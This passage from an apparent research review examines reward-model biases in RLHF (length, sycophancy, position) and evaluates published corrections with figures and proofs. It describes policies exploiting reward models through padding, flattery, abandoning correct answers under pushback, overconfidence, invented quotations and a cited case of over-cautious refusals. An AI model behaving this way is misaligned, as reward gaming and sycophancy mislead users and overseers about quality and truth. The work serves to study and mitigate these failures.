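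Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs, and the preferred response was longer in about 60% of them. They took half of the possible new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2, which brought the total to 2.4 million. If the new pairs favoured neither longer nor shorter responses, adding them would lower the 60% to about 53%. The filter probably helped further, because it would tend to keep pairs in which the ordinary model had wrongly favoured a long, irrelevant answer.

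The results were strong for length. With best-of-64 sampling, the average answer fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The reward model, a pairwise judge built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, also improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Liu and colleagues argue that training on the combined data removes any effect of such cues on the label, but the rules don't guarantee this. A reward model could score on-topic responses above off-topic ones, and then score the longer of two on-topic responses higher. It would rank every new pair correctly and still have the original length bias among responses to the same prompt, where it matters. The shorter answers suggest that the model did not fully learn this two-step rule, perhaps because it was easier to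 learn to give length less weight in general.

### Cues that depend on the prompt

Length fits the assumption behind the shuffle because it can be measured without seeing the prompt, but agreement with the user cannot. "The answer is Saturn" is sycophantic only if the user has suggested Saturn. Under another prompt it is off topic, so the new pairs don't teach the reward model whether it was right to agree. Under its own prompt, the sycophantic answer still beats every unrelated answer. The shuffle could balance stock phrases such as "You're absolutely right", but not the act of agreeing with a false claim.

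With option order, whether the cue is visible in the response alone depends on what the reward model favours. If it favours the letter A, the cue is visible in the response, and the shuffle might weaken it. If it favours whichever option came first, and the response states the option in words, the cue can be identified only by comparing the response with the list in the prompt.

Candidate order needs its own treatment because it is not a property of either response. Liu and colleagues remove this cue by randomly swapping the two responses and their labels. They do not test agreement with the user. They also plant a cue, the opening "Sure, here is the response:", and find that best-of-N picks responses with this opening less often with their reward model than with an ordinary one. The opening can be recognised without the prompt, so it suits their method.

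A single kind of edit to the training data is unlikely to remove all three biases, because correcting length bias requires editing the response, while correcting sycophancy and position bias requires a small edit to the prompt. The prompt edit has to be small because replacing the whole prompt would also remove the question that makes one response better than the other. The developer can combine all of these edits in one training set but has to design each one separately.

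### Two methods that target length and sycophancy together

Two methods from 2026 work on the reward model's training instead, and both report success on length and sycophancy.

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two sets of numbers. The score depends only on a "causal" set of 128, while a "non-causal" set of 512 is meant to hold everything else, such as length and style. During training, an extra network is trained to predict the preference label from the non-causal set, and the reward model is trained to make those predictions fail. Other terms in the loss limit how much information the causal set can hold and require the two sets together to reproduce the original representation.

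The loss does not indicate which cues are misleading. If length predicts the labels, it helps the score when kept in the causal set and the extra network when left in the non-causal set. Training should therefore push length towards the causal set, where it can affect the score. The limit on information may remove weak cues, but the objective alone does not explain why the method would remove a strong one.

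The evidence for this comes from two separate reward models. For length, the researchers plotted the average score that a model trained on maths gave to correct solutions of different lengths. The ordinary reward models scored longer solutions lower, while CausalRM's scores barely changed with length. But the plot compares solutions to different problems, and the difference between scores for different prompts has no fixed meaning in a Bradley-Terry model. Harder problems may also need longer solutions.

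The sycophancy experiment with CausalRM used Anthropic dialogues, with "Sure, here is the response:" planted in 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. On test data where the phrase no longer predicted the label, the ordinary model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM was only 1.7 points less accurate. CausalRM was therefore robust to the planted phrase, but the phrase does not agree with anything the user has said. Liu and colleagues used the same words as an example of a cue unrelated to the prompt.

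Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use a different signal. They reason that a good response should make it possible to work out what the prompt asked. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The four responses share the prompt's intent but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. Its reconstruction error s then enters the reward model's loss:

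loss = −log sigmoid[(r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)]

In the ideal case, the new reward equals the ordinary reward minus k × s, so a response that reveals little about its prompt loses points.

To test the decoder, the researchers rewrote 300 responses, half to be longer and half to be more sycophantic. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. The researchers report only the pooled figure, but if the two halves are the same size, accuracy on each must be at least 75%. Some of this accuracy could come from detecting rewritten text in general, because only one version in each pair was a rewrite.

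The decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, so the signal carries little information about quality. Using it still raised the reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. On pairs of longer and shorter rewrites, the ordinary model favoured one length about three-quarters of the time, while the new model chose each length close to half the time. Lu and colleagues did not test the reward model for sycophancy.

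The decoder may also handle flattery better than false agreement, because generic praise reveals little about the question. But if a user suggests Saturn, an answer that repeats "Saturn" could reveal more about the prompt than the correct answer does, and so have a lower error. Like the shuffle, the method assumes that misleading cues are independent of the prompt. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward answers that are on topic but false, and that it can penalise refusals of harmful requests because they seem off topic.

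### Whether a broad method points to a shared cause

As with any single fix, success on both biases would not show that they share a cause. *Beyond Reward Hacking* also applied its penalty to restaurant reviews, using training data selected so that all positive reviews mentioned food, and the penalty reduced the resulting bias. The penalty works on both this bias and length bias because the developer has specified each correlation, not because the two have a common origin.

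*HARVE* (2026) also corrects several faults with one method. It tests eight reward models on 13 kinds of undeserved high score, finds several directions in the models' activations linked to these faults, and makes the final score insensitive to all of those directions at once. Its analysis suggests that the faults are better described by several dimensions than by isolated surface cues. One method can therefore correct many biases without treating them as a single direction.

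A more informative test would apply the MMD penalty to length alone, then check whether sycophancy also fell among responses of equal length.

### What reward models memorise

The experiments above begin with cues that researchers already suspected. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) instead looked for whatever reward models had picked up from two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM contains conversations with 21 language models. In Community Alignment, all the responses to a prompt come from one model.

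They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of each dataset, so that each preference pair appeared in the training data of 20 copies and was absent from the other 5. Memorisation is the difference between the two groups:

memorisation = average P(correct) when trained on the pair − average P(correct) when not

If the copies trained on a pair give the right label a probability of 0.9 on average, and the others give it 0.4, memorisation is 0.5. A high value means the pair goes against the general rules the model learned from the rest of the data. The researchers then used 84 features of the responses, along with details of the users and models, to predict which pairs had high values.

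In PRISM, the most important feature after the strength of the rater's preference was which model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular models, and had to memorise the cases where a less popular model won. In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for users with no more than secondary education. Almost all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, so the reward models may have learned something about how the developers collected the data.

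The reward models relied more on length and complexity when scoring pairs they had not seen in training than when scoring pairs they had. They learned to favour longer responses and memorised the exceptions, which included preferred answers of a single word. The results were similar for compliance with the user's request.

Sycophancy did not follow this pattern. The three sycophancy features together had little effect on whether the reward models were right. The exception was adopting the user's framing without question. When only the preferred response did this, the reward models were wrong more often on unseen pairs in both datasets. They seem to have overvalued length and, if anything, undervalued this form of sycophancy. Both results came from the same raters, labels and base model, so they are hard to explain by a single influence that raises both biases.

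Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these associations do not establish causes. The main experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, though a scaled-down version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The researchers did not measure position bias.

The result for model identity makes it more plausible that a reward model could learn length bias and sycophancy together by favouring one model's style. A researcher could test this with PRISM, where the competing responses come from different models in the opening turn of a conversation and from the same model in later turns. They could train one reward model on each kind of pair, with the same base model and number of examples, then measure all three biases. If model identity is a common source, length bias and sycophancy should both be smaller in the reward model trained on same-model pairs. Opening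 questions differ from later ones, so a cleaner version would collect both kinds of pair for the same prompts.

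## Penalising length and measuring the other biases

Retraining a reward model on edited data takes time, so developers often keep the model and subtract a penalty for length from its scores. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a policy and tracked the policy's confidence, accuracy and sycophancy as its answers got shorter. They were looking for reward bias substitution, their term for when correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

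### Training with a length penalty

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open assistant, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. During reinforcement learning the policy received

new reward = R − λ × (number of tokens)/100

where R is the reward model's score. The researchers trained four policies at each of three values of λ. At λ = 8, an extra 50 tokens costs four points.

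| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

For the confidence measure, the policy answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and gave a probability that each answer was right. Without a length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to where they were before training, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the changes.

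Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident wording higher, and a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words. However, most of the growth in overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and rising confidence accounted for only 4 of those 19 points. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident wording was responsible.

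The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the figure of 0.41 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per policy, the width must come mostly from differences between the four training runs. The experiment used one starting policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so another combination might lead to a smaller accuracy loss or shift a different behaviour. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, policies trained with a similar penalty exploited the reward with over-cautious refusals.

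### What the sycophancy result means for a shared cause

Penalising length did not significantly change sycophancy. If length bias and sycophancy were the same feature, the penalty should have reduced both. Sycophancy had plenty of room to fall, since the policy abandoned 58% of its correct answers without a penalty. The result is therefore evidence against a very tight link between the two in this policy, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one, because the confidence intervals range from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 10.

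The result is much weaker evidence about where the biases came from. The penalty offsets only the bonus for length, so sycophancy could stay the same even if the reward model learned both biases from the same raters.

The reward model may also not have added any sycophancy for the penalty to remove. The policy abandoned 65% of its correct answers under pushback before training and 58% after training without a penalty. Reinforcement learning had not increased this form of sycophancy, so the experiment could not show whether a length penalty would undo such an increase. A better test would add the penalty to training with a reward model already shown to make a policy more sycophantic.

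### How a length penalty moves another feature

A penalty can change a behaviour that the reward model ignores entirely. Under the ideal solution to the training objective, adding a length penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that shrinks with its length L:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−kL)

Here k is the penalty per unit of length divided by β, the strength of the drift penalty. Short responses become more common, and so does anything that tends to appear in short responses. For a small penalty, the average of another feature f changes by about

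change in f = −k × Cov(f, L)

where the covariance measures how f and length vary together among the policy's responses to the same prompt. If the features follow a joint normal distribution, the formula is exact, and Lamparth and colleagues use that case in their proofs.

For example, if the correlation between agreement and length is −0.2, agreeable responses tend to be slightly shorter. With k at 0.5, average length falls by 0.5 standard deviations and agreement rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. If half of the responses originally counted as endorsing the user, about 54% would do so afterwards. With a correlation of +0.2, agreement would fall by the same amount.

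The formula requires only a correlation between length and agreement in the policy's own responses. It has no term for what raters preferred or how the developer built the data. A length penalty could therefore reduce sycophancy even when the two biases have separate causes, or increase it even when they have the same cause.

The approximation predicts the direction of the change in response length in the training runs above, but not its size. With β at 0.02, the stronger penalty corresponds to k = 0.08/0.02 = 4 per token. The ideal policy would therefore make a response about 55 times less likely for every extra token, and give extremely short answers. The trained policies' responses were only 17% shorter, so training stopped far from that ideal.

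### A shared amplifier

The same reasoning explains how training can amplify several biases together. When the policy trains on a reward r, the average of a feature f changes at first by about Cov(f, r)/β. Shapira and colleagues' theorem gives the condition under which a reward model scores responses that endorse false beliefs higher on average. If this also holds for the policy's own responses, the covariance is positive, and training makes the policy endorse false beliefs more often. Likewise, if longer responses score higher, training makes answers longer.

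The same optimisation then amplifies biases that may have different origins. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.2 for length, because the developer took the preferred responses from a wordy model, and a bonus of 0.2 for agreement, because raters enjoyed being agreed with. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy favours the longer of two otherwise equal responses by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the more agreeable one by the same ratio. Doubling β reduces both ratios to about 2.7 to 1.

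If length and sycophancy fell together after this change, that would not show that they share a source. The stronger drift penalty would also weaken the policy's preference for correct answers, and the reward model would still contain both bonuses, learned in different ways. Measuring the biases in the reward model itself avoids this problem, because its scores don't depend on β.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction for sycophancy that, according to Lamparth and colleagues, changes the policy as little as possible. It targets the growth of sycophancy during training and does not require knowing why raters preferred agreement. Like any correction for a single bias, it could also change length if length and sycophancy are correlated in the policy's responses.

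### Whether agreeable responses are shorter or longer

The effect of a length penalty on sycophancy depends on whether sycophantic responses tend to be longer or shorter than others, and findings differ. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses to Reddit posts, and their results suggest that sycophantic responses are shorter. The 38.7% that endorsed the poster were an estimated 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), and endorsing responses were shorter on average in six of the eight models.

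The separate yes-or-no verdicts were not reliably linked to length. Responses were an estimated 15.0 characters shorter when the verdict favoured the poster, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72.1% of responses. The endorsement label is the better guide to what a length penalty would do, because it describes the text whose length the researchers measured.

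Even the clearer association is probably weak. If responses to the same post had a standard deviation of 500 characters, the correlation between length and endorsement would be at most about −0.12. Cutting 150 characters from the average response would then raise endorsement by less than 2 percentage points. The pushback test in the training runs was far too noisy to detect a change that small.

Other studies group sycophancy with verbosity. In adversarial reward auditing, the detector for each bias partly worked on the other, and the policy trained to exploit length became slightly more sycophantic. By contrast, the warmth training that Ibrahim and colleagues studied increased sycophancy but shortened answers from an average of 877 characters to 734.

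The findings can all be correct, because they concern different kinds of responses. Someone who tells a poster that they were wrong usually has to explain why, while a supportive reply can be brief. But when a policy is trained in a way that exploits errors in the reward model, its responses may gain both flattery and padding. A length penalty could therefore increase sycophancy where supportive replies are shorter, and reduce it where flattery and padding occur together. Developers would need to measure the correlation between length and sycophancy in their own policy's responses before relying on a length penalty to reduce sycophancy, and repeat the measurement as training changes those responses.

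### Two length corrections in best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections that need no retraining. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length for a collection of responses, then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's reward. It assumes that real quality does not depend on length. For the second, Fein and colleagues use a linear probe to remove a length direction from the reward model's activations.

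The test used the same five reward models as before, with prompts from GSM8K and from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest.

On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled the responses to all prompts. But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, and there the results were much worse. The table shows the average correlation within a prompt, and how often a judge preferred the responses chosen with the correction over those chosen without it, after adjusting for length.

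| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: original, calibrated, probe | Win rate: calibrated, probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168, +0.048, +0.005 | 50.4%, 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.099, −0.011 | 48.7%, 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134, −0.065, +0.087 | 50.1%, 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065, −0.138, +0.032 | 48.2%, 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088, −0.228, +0.041 | 51.2%, 51.8% |

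Calibration made all three Skywork models favour shorter responses, and in two of them the new bias was larger than the old one. On the maths problems, it made the four newer models favour longer solutions more strongly than before. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on those problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Suppose, for example, that one prompt gets responses of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 1, and a harder prompt gets responses of 500 and 600 tokens that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt. But longer responses score higher in the pooled data, so a correction based on a straight-line fit would subtract about 0.47 points per 100 tokens. The corrected model would then give the shorter response to each prompt a higher score.

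The probe avoids this problem because its direction comes from long and short responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero in all five models. Four of them selected better responses, but AllenAI-Llama-8B selected worse ones. That model had depended on length the least before the correction, so it had little to gain.

The comparison is slightly unfair to calibration because the re-test kept one setting throughout, while Huang, Qiu and colleagues let users adjust the strength of the correction. They also reported good results, including an average gain of 2.93 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. Both sets of results may be right, since a correction can improve benchmark accuracy and still harm selection among responses to one prompt.

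The re-test measured only length and quality, so neither correction's effect on sycophancy or position bias is known. Measuring sycophancy too would take little extra work. The re-test could include prompts in which the user states a wrong view, and compare how often each reward model's chosen response endorses that view before and after the correction.

### Why a fixed test set cannot show that a bias is gone

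Most evaluations score a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. The effect of a correction depends on which features occur together in the responses of the policy that will use the reward, and the test set does not contain those responses.

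Their proof uses a reward model that adds one point for each standard deviation of length, of a second unwanted feature, and of real quality. The three are unrelated in the test set. The correction removes the length term and gets the same test score every time. The proof then uses the corrected model to train four different policies. The table follows the same construction, with β set to 1 and confidence as the second feature, but reverses one sign so that confidence rises where it falls in the original proof.

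| Policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In policy A, long responses tend to be worse, so removing the reward for length improves quality without changing confidence. In policy D, long responses tend to be better, and the same correction lowers quality. Policies B and C both become more confident, but only B improves in quality. A developer could not distinguish the four policies by their test scores.

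The paper's definition of substitution covers any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease. In the original version of the proof, the second feature decreases, which most developers would welcome. Reversing the sign makes that feature increase, which is the harmful case, and the argument still holds.

To tell the four cases apart, a developer has to train a policy or select responses with both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the resulting responses on quality and on every other unwanted feature. This comparison covers only the features the developer measured. Of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, five lowered quality in at least one setting, twelve improved it without a full check of other features, and thirteen did not isolate the effect on a policy.

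Fixed tests still partly predict how well a reward model works in use. In one experiment that the paper cites, reward models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with performance in reinforcement learning. Such tests are therefore useful for discarding poor reward models, but not for certifying that a correction worked.

Ranking accuracy also misses changes in the size of the scores. A correction that halves every score leaves the rankings the same but has the same effect as doubling β. Reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction would show this change.

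### Correcting five style biases together

If correcting one feature can shift others, it makes sense to correct several at once. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, do this for length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 response pairs, they look for neurons (individual units in the network) whose activation rises or falls with one of these features. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values so that they no longer carry information about the feature.

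The method changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger one. To see how the correction affected a policy, the researchers used each reward model to label pairs of responses and trained Gemma-2-9B on the labels with DPO. The table gives averages per answer for policies trained on GRM's labels. Both the fixed penalty and the calibration correct only for length.

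| Correction to GRM | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,538 | 8.62 | 0.50 | 21.22 |
| Fixed length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 0.66 | 18.30 |
| Length calibration | 1,446 | 8.40 | 0.62 | 19.98 |
| Neuron method | 1,511 | 7.85 | 0.49 | 20.12 |

The length-only corrections also reduced paragraph breaks and bold text, as expected with shorter answers, but they increased exclamation marks. This fits the covariance account, in which correcting length can push different features in different directions. But the increase was small and did not occur with FsfairX, so it may be due to chance.

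The neuron method avoided the side effect partly because its effects were small. It shortened answers by under 2% and had almost no effect on the features of answers from models trained with FsfairX's labels. When the better response was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 77.93% to 78.02%, compared with 85.12% under the fixed length penalty. When the better response was longer, the penalty lowered accuracy from 95.14% to 93.45%, but it still raised overall accuracy more than the neuron method did.

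The neurons' locations give a little evidence about whether biases share components inside a reward model. Most were in early layers, but those that tracked length were mainly in the attention components, while those for the other features were often in the feed-forward components, which process each token separately. Even these simple style features therefore seem to use partly different components. A bias against correcting the user would probably involve later layers too, since Gupta and colleagues found that the signal for giving way to a cue was strongest more than halfway through a language model.

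Shinoda and colleagues did not test sycophancy or position bias. If applied to sycophancy, their method could have the same trade-off as the linear probe, removing useful agreement along with the sycophancy.

### Searching for biases that nobody listed

A fixed list of biases leaves out any that no one has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to search for them. It proposes a feature that a reward model might wrongly favour, tests the proposal, and refines the most promising ones. Refining proposals over several rounds worked better than generating many at once and keeping the best. The researchers also planted biases to check that the search could find them.

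The method tests each proposed feature by rewriting responses to add it while keeping their length the same. A feature passes if adding it raises the reward model's score but a strong language model judges the result to be worse. Lamparth and colleagues report that 10 of 17 candidate features passed for Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the length-penalty experiment. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details.

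A list built around length, sycophancy and position would not include triple spaces. If a policy trained on this reward model stopped padding its answers and started inventing quotations, the usual three tests could all show an improvement while the answers became less truthful. A policy could learn to use the discovered features, but it won't necessarily do so, because it has to produce a feature by chance before training can reinforce it. It would be sensible to run the search on the corrected reward model, add the features it finds to the list, and then measure everything on the list in the policy's responses.

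The search could also help test for common causes if a researcher ran it on two reward models that differ only in who labelled the data. If better checking by raters removed length bias, sycophancy and invented quotations together, all three would plausibly come from raters who did not check. A bias towards triple spaces would probably survive, since few raters would notice them.

### Choosing a remedy by its cause

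The best correction depends on which cause a developer thinks is responsible. The table lists the remedy for each cause and the effect it should have on the other biases if the diagnosis is right.

| Suspected cause | Remedy to try first | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raters do not check quality | Relabel with more time, tools and a list of things to check | Length bias and sycophancy both fall |
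| Raters want agreement | Overrule labels that endorse false claims | Sycophancy falls, and length bias changes only if the two overlap in the data |
| One feature predicts the label | Balance or rewrite the pairs for that feature | That bias falls, and others change only through overlap |
| One model wrote most of the preferred responses | Take both responses from the same model | Every bias learned from that model's style falls |
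| The base model or starting checkpoint | Start from a different checkpoint, or correct the model's activations | Biases may move in different directions |
| The order of responses in the input | Average over both orders, or score responses singly | Only candidate-order bias disappears |
| Amplification during training | Strengthen the drift penalty, or use a smaller N in best-of-N | All biases weaken in the policy, but not in the reward model |

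The table omits a length penalty on the finished score because it doesn't address any of these causes. The penalty is still useful when a developer can't retrain the reward model, or needs shorter answers for other reasons, such as cost. A light penalty with checks on accuracy, confidence and sycophancy is safer than a heavy one chosen only for its effect on length. At λ = 4, responses were 8% shorter and the loss of accuracy was within the noise, while at λ = 8 they were 17% shorter and accuracy fell by 15 points.

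Relabelling is the most expensive remedy in the table. It is also the most informative about a shared cause, because it is the only one that should reduce both length bias and sycophancy by changing how raters judge. A developer could first relabel a few thousand pairs, train one small reward model on the old labels and another on the new ones, and compare all three biases in the two models before paying to relabel the rest.
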